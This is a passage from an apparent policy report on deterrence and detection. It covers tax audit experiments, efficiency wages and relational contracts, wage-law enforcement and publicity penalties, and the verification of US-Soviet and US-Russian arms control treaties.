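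Potential violators should lower their estimate of the risk as time passes without an inspection. Suppose a plant manager thinks that inspectors visit 20% of plants a year, and believes this about as firmly as if she had seen two visits in ten years. After n further years without a visit, a standard rule for updating beliefs puts her estimate at 2/(10 + n). If she complies only while she believes the risk is at least 15%, she will start to violate after four years without a visit. A visit in the first year would have raised her estimate to 3/11, or 27%, and kept her in compliance through another nine years without one.

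The manager would learn faster by talking to managers at other plants. If ten of them talk and find that none had an inspection this year, her estimate of the inspection rate drops to 10% at once. With a true rate of 5%, all ten would go uninspected in about 60% of years. Gossip can therefore correct an exaggerated fear quickly, although it would spread news of a crackdown just as fast.

### Overweighting small risks

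Even someone who knows the true probability may not act on it. In 1992 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman used people's choices between gambles to estimate how much weight they give to a known probability p of a loss:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ), with γ ≈ 0.69

By this formula, people treat a 1% risk as if it were about 4% and a 5% risk as about 11%. But they underweight large risks, treating a 90% risk as about 77%.

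If a violator overweights small risks and underweights larger ones, but is otherwise risk-neutral, a fine of ten times the gain deters him once the true risk of detection reaches about 4%, instead of 10%. When the fine is only twice the gain, the threshold rises from 50% to about 57%. Overweighting therefore strengthens deterrence most where detection is rare and penalties are heavy. But an agency can't rely on this effect, because people differ a lot and sometimes ignore very small risks.

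### Letters that threaten an audit

In January 1995, the Minnesota Department of Revenue told 1,724 randomly chosen taxpayers by letter that it would closely examine the returns they were about to file. The department also threatened to review earlier years if it found irregularities (Coleman 1996, *The Minnesota Income Tax Compliance Experiment*). The tax year was already over, so recipients could change little except what they reported.

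Blumenthal, Christian and Slemrod (2001), in *Taxpayer response to an increased probability of audit*, compared taxpayers who got the letter with taxpayers who didn't. Recipients with low and middle incomes increased their tax payments relative to the comparison group. The effect was much stronger among those with more opportunity to evade, such as people with business or farm income. It wasn't statistically significant among the rest, which makes sense if employers had already reported most of their income.

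Among people with incomes above $100,000, however, Blumenthal and colleagues found that reported tax fell sharply relative to the comparison group. Coleman's earlier report for the department describes a mixed reaction with only a slight net effect on taxes, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but neither report found the increase that deterrence theory predicts.

Slemrod suggests that wealthy taxpayers and their accountants see an audit as a negotiation, in which a low report is the opening bid. If so, the tax they eventually paid may not have fallen. A guaranteed audit also removes one reason to report more, which is to avoid being audited. Over 90% of this group already used professional help, and the letter didn't make them more likely to hire it, though it may have changed the advice they got.

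The Minnesota letters promised everyone the same close examination, so they can't show whether people respond to the size of the risk. Bérgolo and colleagues designed their experiment to test this. In 2015 Uruguay's tax authority sent letters to about 20,000 firms. Some letters contained only general information, while others also gave the probability of an audit within three years and the typical penalty for evasion. The researchers calculated these figures from random samples of 50 firms similar to the recipient, so comparable firms received very different numbers by chance. Across the letters, the audit probability ranged from 2% to 25% and the penalty from 15% to 68%.

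Adding these figures to the letter raised firms' payments of value-added tax by 6.3% over the next year. The researchers estimate that this eliminated about a quarter of the evasion. But the size of the figures made no detectable difference. Firms that read an audit probability of 2–5% paid 8.8% more than firms with the general letter, and firms that read 19–25% paid 5.6% more. Larger penalties had no visible effect either. In a separate group of firms on its list for possible audits, the authority told half that their chance of being audited was 25% and the other half that it was 50%. Payments did not differ consistently between the two halves.

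In the survey nine months later, firms that had read the audit figures put their risk of an audit at 35.2%, below the 40.7% in the comparison group. The letters seem to have raised payments while lowering the believed risk. Bérgolo and colleagues conclude that the mention of audits frightened owners, much as a scarecrow frightens birds, and that owners then ignored how likely an audit was.

The survey covered only 365 firms that had received the figures and 137 that hadn't, so the drop in believed risk is less certain than the rise in payments. Some owners may have taken the letter as a sign that the authority was watching them, even though the authority told them it had picked recipients at random. That could explain why the letters raised payments, but not why the figures in them made no difference to how much firms paid.

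The stated probability of an audit did matter in Denmark, where Kleven and colleagues followed up their audit experiment with letters to employees. Slemrod reports that 13.4% of employees who got no letter corrected their income upward, compared with 14.5% of those who faced a 50% chance of an audit and about 15.4% of those who faced a certain one. Perhaps people grasp the certainty of an audit more easily than the difference between a 5% and a 20% chance of one.

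The effect of such letters doesn't last. In Uruguay it fell by more than half in the second year and was no longer distinguishable from zero. Bérgolo and colleagues note that a similar campaign in Chile had lost nearly all its effect by the 18th month.

### What an audit does to later compliance

An audit reminds a taxpayer that examiners exist and shows her how much they notice, so it can make her either more or less careful. In laboratory experiments, participants often declare less income right after an audit. Economists call this the bomb-crater effect, after the mistaken belief that a second bomb won't land in the same crater.

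Norway's random audits give little sign of that effect. *Do Audits Improve Future Tax Compliance in the Absence of Penalties?* (Hebous, Jia and colleagues, 2020) studied about 30,000 people who had claimed between 5,000 and 50,000 kroner in miscellaneous deductions. The tax authority randomly audited roughly a tenth of such people in 2009, 2010 and 2011 and found mistakes or false claims in 36% of the audited returns. The people it cleared didn't change their behavior, while those it corrected claimed 12% less the next year and were still claiming 5% less in the fifth year.

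The authority fined only 1.5% of those it corrected, so Hebous and colleagues think many had learned which deductions the law allows. Fear of another correction could have the same effect, and the study can't fully separate the two. Comparing people by audit result also gives weaker evidence than the random selection does, because nobody knows which unaudited people had made false claims. When the researchers compared everyone the authority audited with everyone it didn't, the effect was clear only in the first year.

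The kind of audit matters as well. Beer, Erard and colleagues (2025), in *Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance*, report on about 380,000 self-employed Americans, comparing those whose 2014 returns the IRS audited with similar people it left alone. They separate audits that began before the taxpayer filed the next year's return from those that began later:

| Type of audit | Change in tax reported afterward |
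|---|---|
| Face-to-face, early | +42% on average over two years |
| Face-to-face, late | +21% |
| By mail, early | −3% in the first year, −6% in the second |
| By mail, late | +26% |

A face-to-face audit costs the IRS about $6,400 and a mail audit about $560, and by 2023 the IRS was doing around 85% of its audits by mail. In a survey of people the IRS had audited by mail, most said they hadn't been audited. But this can't fully explain the negative effect, because late audits by mail worked well. Beer and colleagues could not explain the difference. Some of the differences may also come from how the IRS chose whom to audit, although the researchers adjusted for more than 200 characteristics.

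Kasper and Alm, in *Audits, Audit Effectiveness, and Post-audit Tax Compliance*, tested what happens when audits miss some hidden income. In each of 28 rounds, their 333 participants received an income, decided how much to declare, and might then be audited at random. An audit detected between 30% and 100% of the income a participant had hidden. Before each decision, participants saw the chance of an audit and the share of hidden income it would detect.

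After an audit that detected everything, participants declared about 4 percentage points more of their income in the next round than similar participants who had not been audited. Kasper and Alm estimate that an audit that detects nothing lowers the share declared by about 5 points. This estimate is only marginally significant, and it is an extrapolation because no audit in the experiment was that ineffective. For an audit that is 30% effective, the estimates imply a drop of about 2 points. Both the increase and the decrease disappeared after one round.

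A purely calculating participant would not have reacted, because the screen already showed the odds for the next round. Real taxpayers don't have that information, so an audit that misses hidden income gives them a good reason to think evasion is safe. This may make the effect stronger and longer-lasting outside the laboratory. *Tax compliance after an audit* (Kasper and Rablen, 2022) suggests that real taxpayers also think they can lower their risk of an audit by declaring more, while laboratory audits happen regardless of what participants do.

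### Certainty and severity of punishment

People learn more from experience about the chance of a penalty than about its size. Kasper and Alm found that participants responded to how much the last audit had detected, and found no sign that the fine they had paid drove this response. No penalty will deter a party that is sure it won't be caught, because it expects to pay nothing, however large the fine is.

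Telling people how severe a penalty is has more effect when they don't already know. Officials in Detroit wrote to people they suspected of not filing a return for the city's income tax. Slemrod reports that stating the legal penalty in the letter raised the response rate from 3% to 10%. Quoting the person's federal income, showing that the city had a record of it, also raised the response rate. Uruguayan firms already had a good idea of the average penalty, which may be partly why the figures in the letters they received made no difference.

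For parties that deal with inspectors regularly, making punishment more certain seems more useful than making it harsher. Announcing a penalty takes little effort, though, and is worth doing wherever people underestimate how severe it is.

### Whether to publish inspection rates

Tax authorities mostly keep their audit rates secret, and overestimates like those in Uruguay give them a reason to. Suppose the deterrence threshold is 20%, and 60% of firms believe the risk of an audit is 40% while the rest believe it is 5%. If the agency publishes nothing, 60% of firms comply. If it publishes its true rate and firms act on it, none comply when the rate is 12% and all comply when it is 25%. Publication therefore helps an agency whose true rate is above the threshold and can hurt one whose rate is below it.

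The Uruguayan experiment suggests that the harm may be smaller than this, since firms paid more tax after reading figures far below what most of them believed. But they read those figures in a certified letter from the tax authority, and a table in an annual report would probably frighten far fewer people. In favor of openness, Hebous and colleagues cite a laboratory experiment in which announcing audit rates in advance improved compliance.

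Secrecy is also hard to maintain, because parties can count visits and share what they learn. In the United States, taxpayers can look up past audit rates. TRAC's *Percent of High Income Individual Returns Audited* shows that the rate for one group of high earners fell from 5.28% in 1992 to 0.69% in 2001. Anyone who followed these figures could see that the risk of an audit had fallen by about 87%.

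An agency can publish its overall inspection rate without revealing when it will inspect or how it picks its targets. Those details are much more useful to a violator, as in the case of the pollution monitors with published schedules. Slemrod describes a similar case in Spain, where a special tax unit monitors firms with revenues above €6 million. An unusually large number of firms report revenues just below that threshold.

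The other parties to a treaty also need to know the detection probability, because without it, a year with no reported violations gives them little assurance. The best policy for most agreements is probably to make the overall detection probability high enough to deter violations, publish it, and keep inspection dates and selection criteria secret.

### Large companies and states

Most of this evidence comes from individuals and small firms, whose owners may act on fear or forget a letter within a year. Bérgolo and colleagues excluded firms that had paid more than $100,000 in the previous year, partly because the letter might not have reached the person who made tax decisions.

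A large company can hire specialists to estimate the true risk, and they may use each audit to predict when the next will come. Hebous and colleagues cite research finding that US corporations paid less tax immediately after an audit and then gradually paid more. One explanation is that the companies expected a few years without an audit and became more careful as the next one approached. The high-income taxpayers in Minnesota, most of whom had professional advisers, also did not respond to the threat of an audit as a simple theory of deterrence would predict.

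None of these experiments involved states, so applying their results to states is an inference. A government can have its intelligence service study the inspectors' budget, instruments and past failures. It can also commit a small violation that it could pass off as a mistake and see whether anyone reacts. If nobody does, it has learned something about the inspectors and may try a larger violation.

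Governments can misjudge the risk, for example because officials tell a leader what he wants to hear. Such errors partly cancel out among millions of taxpayers, but in an agreement between a few states, one government that underestimates the risk may wreck it.

The designers of such an agreement should therefore assume that a violator knows the true detection probability, and treat any extra deterrence from overestimates as a bonus. They also need to prevent underestimates. Inspectors could help by demonstrating what they can detect, for instance in trial inspections where one party hides something and the inspectors try to find it. But a convincing demonstration may also teach a violator what to avoid.

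## Employment contracts and the threat of losing the relationship

Most employers can't fine a worker who slacks off, but they can dismiss her. The threat of dismissal deters her if the job is worth much more to her than any other she could find. An employer that pays well can therefore supervise less. Many other agreements hold for similar reasons, including some that no court enforces.

### The no-shirking condition

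In *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984) worked out the lowest wage at which the threat of dismissal is enough to keep workers from shirking. In their model, a worker either makes an effort, which she dislikes as much as losing e dollars a month, or shirks. Her employer can't infer her effort from the output, but detects shirking at a rate of q per month, so a shirker is caught and fired after 1/q months on average.

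Let V be the value to her of having the job, counting everything she expects afterward, and let U be the value of being unemployed. If she shirks for a month, she saves e and runs a risk q of losing V − U. She therefore works if:

q(V − U) ≥ e

This is the deterrence threshold again, with the value of the job taking the place of the fine.

The size of V − U depends on the wage w, the monthly benefit z she would receive while unemployed, and three rates: a, at which unemployed people find jobs, b, at which workers leave jobs for unrelated reasons such as moving away, and the interest rate r. For a worker who doesn't shirk:

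rV = w − e − b(V − U)

rU = z + a(V − U)

The first equation says that the return on having a job is the wage minus the cost of effort, less the expected loss from having to leave. The second says that the return on being unemployed is the benefit plus the expected gain from finding work. Subtracting one from the other gives the expression that Acemoglu (2024), in *Efficiency Wages*, also uses:

V − U = (w − e − z)/(a + b + r)

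Putting this into the first condition produces the no-shirking condition:

w ≥ z + e + (e/q)(a + b + r)

A wage of z + e would be just enough to make a worker take the job, because it matches what she would get without the job (z) and compensates her for her effort (e). The rest of her wage is a premium that makes her afraid to lose the job.

Suppose effort costs her $500 a month, the unemployment benefit is $1,500, 2% of workers leave each month for unrelated reasons, and the interest rate is 1% a month. The lowest monthly wage that prevents shirking then depends on how quickly the employer catches shirkers and how quickly they find new jobs:

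| Average time to catch a shirker | New job takes 1 month | New job takes 5 months | New job takes 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | $3,030 | $2,230 | $2,130 |
| 5 months | $4,575 | $2,575 | $2,325 |
| 10 months | $7,150 | $3,150 | $2,650 |
| 20 months | $12,300 | $4,300 | $3,300 |
| 50 months | $27,750 | $7,750 | $5,250 |

If a worker would need five months to find another job and her employer takes ten to catch shirking, the employer has to pay a premium of $1,150 a month above the basic $2,000 to deter it. The job is then worth $5,000 more to her than unemployment, which is ten times what she gains from a month of shirking. If the employer takes twice as long to catch shirking, the premium has to double. Closer supervision that cuts the time from 20 months to ten is therefore worth up to $1,150 per worker each month.

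One firm can make its jobs more attractive than other jobs, but all firms can't do so at once. Shapiro and Stiglitz show that when every firm raises its wages, firms hire fewer people, and the resulting unemployment makes dismissal costly. With full employment, a fired worker would immediately find an equally good job, so no wage would stop her from shirking. (In practice, moving costs, a bad reputation and the loss of skills that only one employer needs can also make dismissal costly.)

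A worker could instead post a deposit that she forfeits if she shirks. Many workers couldn't afford one, and the employer would gain by falsely accusing her and keeping the money. Courts would struggle to settle the dispute because they observe her effort even less well than the employer does. A wage that starts low and rises with seniority has the same problem, since the employer could fire workers just before the higher pay begins. In the basic model, an employer gains nothing by firing an honest worker, because it has to pay her replacement the same wage.

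### Promises that no court enforces

A relational contract is a promise that people keep only because they want to continue the relationship. For instance, an employer may promise a bonus for good work. A court couldn't easily decide whether the work was good, but if the employer never pays, its staff will soon stop trying or leave.

Suppose a supplier earns v dollars a month more from one customer than it could earn elsewhere, and expects to keep that customer for another n months. It could save G once by delivering inferior material. The customer would notice with probability p and leave. If we ignore interest, cheating stops paying when:

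p ≥ G/(nv)

If the supplier earns an extra $10,000 a month and could save $20,000 by cheating, the threshold depends on how long it expects the relationship to last:

| Further months expected | Deterrence threshold |
|---|---|
| 100 | 2% |
| 20 | 10% |
| 10 | 20% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 2 | 100% |
| 1 | None (cheating always pays) |

The customer may be tempted too, for example to refuse to pay for a delivery. Each side then has to expect enough from the future to stay honest. If S is their joint gain from a month of trading, and the subscripts stand for the two sides, they can find a division of S that keeps both honest only if:

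G₁/p₁ + G₂/p₂ ≤ nS

When cheating is hard to detect, the side that could get away with it needs a larger share of the joint gain to stay honest. Suppose the joint gain is $30,000 a month for 20 months, or $600,000 in total. The supplier could gain $20,000 by cheating, with a 10% risk of detection, so it needs a share of at least $200,000. The customer could gain $50,000 but would certainly be caught, so it needs at least $50,000. Together they need $250,000, well below the total. But if the supplier's risk of detection falls to 3%, it needs about $667,000, and no division of the $600,000 will keep it honest.

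### When the future is not worth enough

A known end date can ruin a relational contract. In the last month, the supplier has no future business to lose, so a purely calculating supplier will cheat. If the customer expects this and plans to leave regardless, the supplier has nothing to lose in the month before either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier month. An uncertain end date avoids the problem as long as both sides expect the relationship to last long enough. Real people often cooperate until near a known end, perhaps because they care about their reputation or don't reason that far back.

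Good outside options weaken the threat of dismissal, much as a short future does. In the table of wages, an employer that takes ten months to catch a shirker has to pay $3,150 if the worker would need five months to find another job, but $7,150 if the worker would need only one. Employers can reduce this problem by asking for references, because a record of shirking then makes the next job harder to get.

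The threat to leave must also be credible. A customer with only one possible supplier may complain and then keep buying, and a supplier that expects this has little reason to be honest.

Ambiguous evidence is most harmful when the parties treat every bad result as cheating. Suppose the supplier that earns an extra $10,000 a month also faces a 1% chance each month that the relationship ends for unrelated reasons. Deliveries made with inferior material fail 30% of the time, those made with good material never fail, and the customer leaves after any failure. The supplier would then forgo a one-time gain of up to $297,000 from using inferior material.

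If 10% of deliveries fail even with good material, an honest supplier can expect to keep the customer for only about nine months, so it has much less to lose. Cheating also raises its risk of a failed delivery by only 20 percentage points, instead of 30. The largest gain from cheating that it would turn down falls to about $18,000.

The customer could wait for more evidence. If it leaves only after the fourth failure in 12 monthly deliveries, it will wrongly leave an honest supplier in about 3% of years, compared with 72% if it leaves after the first. It would still leave about half of the suppliers that cheat all year, but those suppliers would already have profited for months. A supplier that keeps count could also cheat until its third failure and then behave.

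### Cheating at a call center

In *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management* (2002), Daniel Nagin, James Rebitzer and colleagues tested whether employees behave like the calculating workers in these models. They ran a field experiment with a company whose employees phoned people to ask for donations. The employees' pay depended partly on how many pledges they reported, so they could earn more by inventing pledges. The company called some of the supposed donors back to check.

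During the experiment, the company varied how many of the false pledges it appeared to catch. Many employees cheated more when it seemed to catch fewer, as the theory predicts, but many others did not respond to the change. Those who took advantage of the weaker monitoring tended to think the company treated its staff unfairly.

This suggests that good treatment can partly replace detection, and not only because it makes the job worth more. But the company didn't assign fair and unfair treatment at random. Dishonest employees may think worse of their employer or use its unfairness as an excuse.

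### Can control backfire?

If some people work well out of goodwill, an employer that checks on them may lose some of that goodwill. Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld tested this in a laboratory experiment in 2006. One participant received 120 points and chose how many to give up for a partner, who received two points for each one given up. Before that choice, the partner decided whether to set a minimum.

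When the available minimum was 10 points, participants gave an average of 23 if their partner left them free to choose and only 17.5 if the partner imposed the minimum. With a minimum of 5 points, the averages were about 25 and 12. If all participants were purely selfish, they would give nothing when free and exactly the minimum when it was imposed, so imposing one would always help. With a minimum of 20, the difference was small, because the higher minimum forced selfish participants to give more.

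Falk and Kosfeld concluded that participants saw the minimum as a sign of distrust. This fits other laboratory evidence that the effect disappears when the same minimum binds both sides. That evidence is encouraging for agreements with mutual inspections.

Attempts to repeat the result have partly succeeded. FORRT's *The Hidden Costs of Control*, an entry in a replication database, lists one follow-up paper, by Ziegelmeyer and colleagues (2012), and classes its outcome as mixed. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues repeated the experiment four times and largely confirmed that control has hidden costs, but these were usually too small to make control counterproductive overall.

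In *Adverse effects of control*, Herz and Zihlmann (2024) ran a field experiment with paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labor market. Introducing a control mechanism into an existing work relationship significantly reduced performance, mainly on difficult tasks. Performance on simple tasks didn't change.

Control therefore seems most likely to backfire when it is too weak to restrain selfish people and the work depends on effort that is hard to measure. This risk is a reason to explain inspections and apply them to everyone, but a poor reason to abandon them. Losing goodwill also matters less when there was little to begin with, as between rivals.

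### Employers who underpay

Employers can cheat as well, most simply by paying less than the legal wage. In the United States, the Fair Labor Standards Act requires most employers to pay a federal minimum wage and a higher rate for overtime. An employer that breaks these rules must pay the missing wages and may owe the workers the same amount again in damages. The Department of Labor can add a civil penalty if the violation was willful or repeated.

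Stansbury (2021), in *Do US Firms Have an Incentive to Comply with the FLSA*, calculated the deterrence threshold for different penalties:

| What the employer expects to pay if detected | Deterrence threshold |
|---|---|
| The typical amount for a first violation | 88% |
| The typical amount for a repeat violation | 78% |
| The typical amount for a first violation, plus damages | 47% |
| Damages and a very high civil penalty for a first violation | About 33% |

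An 88% threshold means that the employer pays only about $1.14 for each dollar it kept from its workers.

The real chance of detection is much lower for many firms. Stansbury reports that the chance of a federal inspection in a given year may be as low as 2%, even in sectors with a high risk of violations. At that rate, the chance of an inspection over five years is about 10%. The law generally limits back wages to the last two years, or three if the violation was willful, so the firm would keep some of its savings even if inspectors caught it.

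Workers can complain or sue, so an employer's risk of being caught is higher than the inspection rate. But many workers don't know that their employer is breaking the law, and the threat of dismissal, which also makes them work hard, can keep others quiet.

*Incentives to Comply with the Minimum Wage in the US and UK* (Stansbury, 2024) updates these figures with data on all 160,992 cases since 2005 in which the department found that an employer owed back wages. The department classed 89% of them as first violations that weren't willful, which made them ineligible for civil penalties, and it assessed damages in only 7% of those. So at least four in five of the employers it caught paid the workers nothing beyond the wages they already owed. Many of these violations may have been honest mistakes, but a firm that underpays on purpose evidently has a good chance of passing for one that made a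 mistake.

Penalties have since become somewhat tougher. The department assessed damages in fewer than 1% of cases before 2012 and in more than 30% by 2022–2023. Even so, Stansbury puts the threshold for typical firms at 47–83% in the United States and 44–56% in the United Kingdom. A 25% chance of a successful private lawsuit would be enough in the United States, partly because the employer may have to pay both sides' lawyers. She doubts that any realistic increase in inspections could reach the thresholds for government enforcement without higher penalties.

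The threat of prosecution hardly changes employers' incentive to comply. Between 1994 and 2020, there were 38 criminal convictions for violations of the minimum wage and overtime rules, of which four led to fines and none to prison.

Firms risk even less when they fire a worker for trying to organize a union. The National Labor Relations Act forbids this but allows only remedies that make up the worker's losses, such as reinstatement and back pay. Stansbury cites an estimate that unionization lowers a firm's market value by about $60,000 per unionized worker. For a firm with 100 workers, reducing the chance of unionization by one percentage point would therefore be worth about $60,000, which may well exceed the back pay. She calculates that an illegal dismissal can be profitable even if the firm is certain to be caught.

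### Why many employers still comply

Violations are common in some industries, which is consistent with these thresholds. Stansbury cites a survey in which 68% of frontline workers in low-wage industries reported at least one pay-related violation in a given week, and random inspections that found violations at 40% of fast-food workplaces. But *Understanding Wage Theft*, a study of how employers respond to minimum wage increases, finds that most comply, although underpayment is not rare.

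Compliance costs many employers nothing, because they couldn't hire anyone for less than the legal minimum. The federal minimum wage was 31% of the median US wage in 2021. An employer that underpays may also lose workers, get less effort from them, or damage its reputation, and the thresholds don't account for these effects.

At least some employers still seem to weigh the penalties. Stansbury cites evidence that US states with higher penalties have fewer minimum wage violations.

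The department has one sanction that works directly through business relationships. It can block the sale of goods that a firm made while breaking wage law, which can cost many times the usual penalty. Companies that buy from subcontractors therefore have a reason to check how those subcontractors pay their staff. The department used this power in 43% of its cases in textile, clothing and leather industries but in only 0.15% of cases elsewhere. The sanction has not eliminated violations, which random inspections have found at 85% of garment workplaces.

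### Publicity as a penalty

Regulators can also deter violations by publicizing them. The UK government names employers that underpay, and the US Department of Labor publishes its cases online. Stansbury warns that publicity does little to a firm that has no well-known brand or doesn't deal with the public.

The best evidence on publicity comes from workplace safety. In 2009 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began issuing press releases about workplaces with large penalties, generally $40,000 or more. In *Regulation by Shaming*, Matthew Johnson (2020) compared what happened around workplaces with penalties just above and just below the cutoff. These cases were otherwise similar, so the press release probably explains the difference.

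After OSHA issued a press release about one workplace's safety violations, other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometers had 73% fewer violations in later inspections, and injuries also fell. Johnson estimates that OSHA would need 210 more inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did.

Johnson finds evidence that these employers mainly wanted to keep their own workers from demanding better conditions or leaving, though some may have thought that OSHA was more likely to inspect them or would fine them more heavily. If they were mainly worried about their workers' reactions, publicity should work best where workers have other jobs to go to or a union to speak for them, and less well for the vulnerable workers whom wage inspectors also struggle to protect.

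## Arms control and detection in time to respond

No court or employer can punish a government that cheats on an arms control agreement, so the main restraint is what its rivals might do when they find out. Podvig and Woolf explain in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* (2019) that the treaties between Washington and Moscow set up no independent body to judge disputes or punish violators. Each side collected its own evidence, decided for itself whether the other was complying, and raised its concerns in a joint commission. If talks failed, either side could withdraw from the treaty.

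### After detection

In his 1961 article "After Detection—What?", Iklé distinguished two kinds of military response to a violation. A restorative response returns the balance to where it would have been without the treaty, for example by building the weapons that the treaty banned. A punitive response goes further and can leave the violator worse off than if it had never cheated.

Merely restoring the balance after a violation is a weak deterrent. Roberts quotes Iklé's summary of the cheater's position: "heads you lose, tails we're even". In the earlier formula, p ≥ G/(G + L), this response removes the gain G but adds no loss L, so only certain detection would deter. If the rival instead starts an arms race that inflicts a loss four times the gain the violator hoped for, a 20% chance of detection is enough.

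But a punitive response means higher defense spending and fiercer military competition. Iklé was pessimistic that governments would accept this, and in some cases they didn't. *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (2018), a study by the National Institute for Public Policy, a US think tank, examines four cases, including Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty. Germany announced in 1935 that it was rearming, so other governments didn't have to detect the violation. Within months, Britain signed a naval agreement that accepted part of the buildup.

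NIPP (2026) argues that the United States has a similar weakness. To keep negotiations going, it tends to avoid confronting violators and keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. But there can be good reasons to stay in an agreement. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* reports that when US officials considered leaving other arms control agreements over a Russian violation, several analysts warned that this would remove all limits on Russia's nuclear forces.

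A treaty with many members can also be harder to enforce because a violation may threaten only a few of them. Roberts observed in 2001 that Middle Eastern governments showed little interest in making North Korea comply with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that East Asian governments showed little interest in Iraq. Allies also have to believe the evidence of a violation. Roberts reports that many US allies came to distrust US accusations after the Reagan administration failed to convince them that the Soviet Union and its allies were using chemical and biological weapons in Asia.

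### Finding significant violations in time

Detection has to come early enough to leave time for a response. Suppose a secret missile program would start to change the military balance after four years, and a rival needs three years to build a counter to it. The rival then has to discover the program within the first year to have its counter ready in time. If it has a 10% chance of discovering the program each month, it has a 72% chance of doing so within that year, compared with more than 99% over all four years.

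If the rival keeps designs and factories ready so that it can respond in one year instead of three, the chance of detecting a violation in time rises to 98%. Preparing a response can therefore help as much as hiring better inspectors.

US officials based their verification standard on this idea, although they argued for years over what to call it. The Carter administration described SALT II as "adequately" verifiable. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification*, an official report conceded that some cheating might go undetected but held that the United States would discover, in time to respond, any violation large enough to change the nuclear balance.

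The Mershon Center's *SALT II* (1979) works through the example of a new missile, which has to go through research, development, testing, production and deployment. The United States had at least a fair chance of noticing each stage after research. If that chance were only 50% per stage, the program would go unnoticed through all four about 6% of the time. This assumes that the stages are independent, and it counts discoveries at deployment, which may come too late. The chance of discovery during development or testing would be 75%.

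The Reagan administration replaced the standard of "adequate" verification with "effective" verification. SIPRI's *The politics of verification*, a chapter of Krass's book, finds that officials never made the new standard entirely clear. Eugene Rostow, the first head of the US arms control agency under Reagan, kept the requirement to detect real threats in time to respond, and added that treaties should leave less room for ambiguous situations. Some critics of the old standard went further and wanted proof that the Soviet Union was not cheating anywhere, which no amount of evidence can provide. One of them liked to point out that the United States had never found anything the Soviets had successfully hidden, which is true by definition.

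The Reagan administration ended up defending its own treaty with much the same test as Carter's. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned US and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. Nitze (1987), one of Reagan's arms control advisers, conceded in the speech *Beyond the Summit* that the Soviet Union might be able to hide a missile somewhere. But he argued that it couldn't test hidden missiles, train troops to use them or maintain bases for them without the United States noticing. Without testing, training and bases, the missiles would have little military value.

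The deeper disagreement was about which violations matter. People who thought nuclear weapons were useful only for deterring a nuclear attack could tolerate fairly large violations, because each side could still retaliate. Those who thought a lead in numbers gave a country political leverage wanted to catch much smaller ones. SIPRI describes a proposal to end the production of nuclear explosives that required monitors to detect secret production only if it exceeded 10% of the US stockpile over ten years. An extra 1% a year would hardly upset the balance but would be enough for at least 1,000 bombs a year. Harold Brown, Carter's defense secretary, said that a president who called this adequate would quite likely end up on the front page of *The New York Times*.

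Governments have also decided how many inspections to demand on political grounds. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) reports that in 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, while the United States asked for seven. Neither number came from a technical calculation. The two governments never agreed on a complete ban, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the only kind that required on-site inspections.

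SIPRI finds no objective answer to how likely detection must be. A 30% chance might be enough to deter a violator, but the other side might need 90% to feel safe. SIPRI says the required level depends on how hostile the parties are and what a violator would gain by succeeding.

### Four violations compared

Four well-known cases show how differently detection and response can turn out:

| Violation | Time hidden | How it came to light | What followed |
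|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons, banned by a 1972 convention | About 14 years after the ban took effect, though suspicions arose earlier | A senior scientist defected to Britain in 1989 | Private pressure, a Russian admission in 1992, and visits that left many questions open |
| Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, in breach of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | A few years at most | US intelligence noticed the construction | Six years of denials, then a promise to dismantle it |
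| Iraq's secret nuclear program before 1991 | Roughly a decade | Inspections after Iraq lost the Gulf War | Forced dismantling, sanctions, and eventually a war over weapons that no longer existed |
| Russia's 9M729 missile, in breach of the INF Treaty | Around five years from the first reported tests | US intelligence, which kept its evidence secret | Denials, and the end of the treaty in 2019 |

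The radar was a huge structure in the open. The Soviet biological and early Iraqi nuclear programs lasted much longer because they could be hidden among permitted work. Soviet scientists developed weapons in institutes that also did civilian research, and the convention didn't provide for inspections. Iraq did some of its secret work in buildings that international inspectors didn't see, at a nuclear research center they visited regularly.

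The Soviet program employed tens of thousands of people. If each of them had been even slightly likely to expose it, independently of the others, it would have become public almost at once. But the Soviet government kept most staff ignorant of the program's full purpose and could punish anyone who talked.

In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States raised the case the next year, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this explanation plausible. Outsiders had clear evidence of an incident but not of its cause.

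The US response to the Krasnoyarsk radar, once detected, had little to do with how dangerous the violation was. According to Podvig and Woolf, the radar could not have helped much to defend Soviet territory against missiles. The treaty required such radars to stand at the edge of the country and face outward, and Soviet planners had apparently chosen an inland site for convenience. The United States still insisted on complete dismantling. US officials reportedly warned that the Senate would be unlikely to approve START, a treaty to reduce long-range nuclear weapons, while the radar stood. Mikhail Gorbachev wanted START, and in 1989 he agreed to dismantle the radar.

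By contrast, the United States ignored a more significant case in 2007. START banned adding warheads to an existing type of missile, and new types had to be substantially different. Russia put several warheads on its single-warhead Topol-M missile, declared it a new type and called it the RS-24. This let Russia deploy hundreds of warheads it couldn't have otherwise. The two governments wanted to avoid a dispute, so they agreed that Russia would attach a red-painted box to the RS-24's container to distinguish it from the Topol-M.

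The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue*, however, argues that US verification had failed to deter Soviet violations and that many were militarily significant, citing the SS-25 missile. Podvig and Woolf's view that the nuclear balance could withstand some cheating depends on the doctrine that nuclear superiority has little use.

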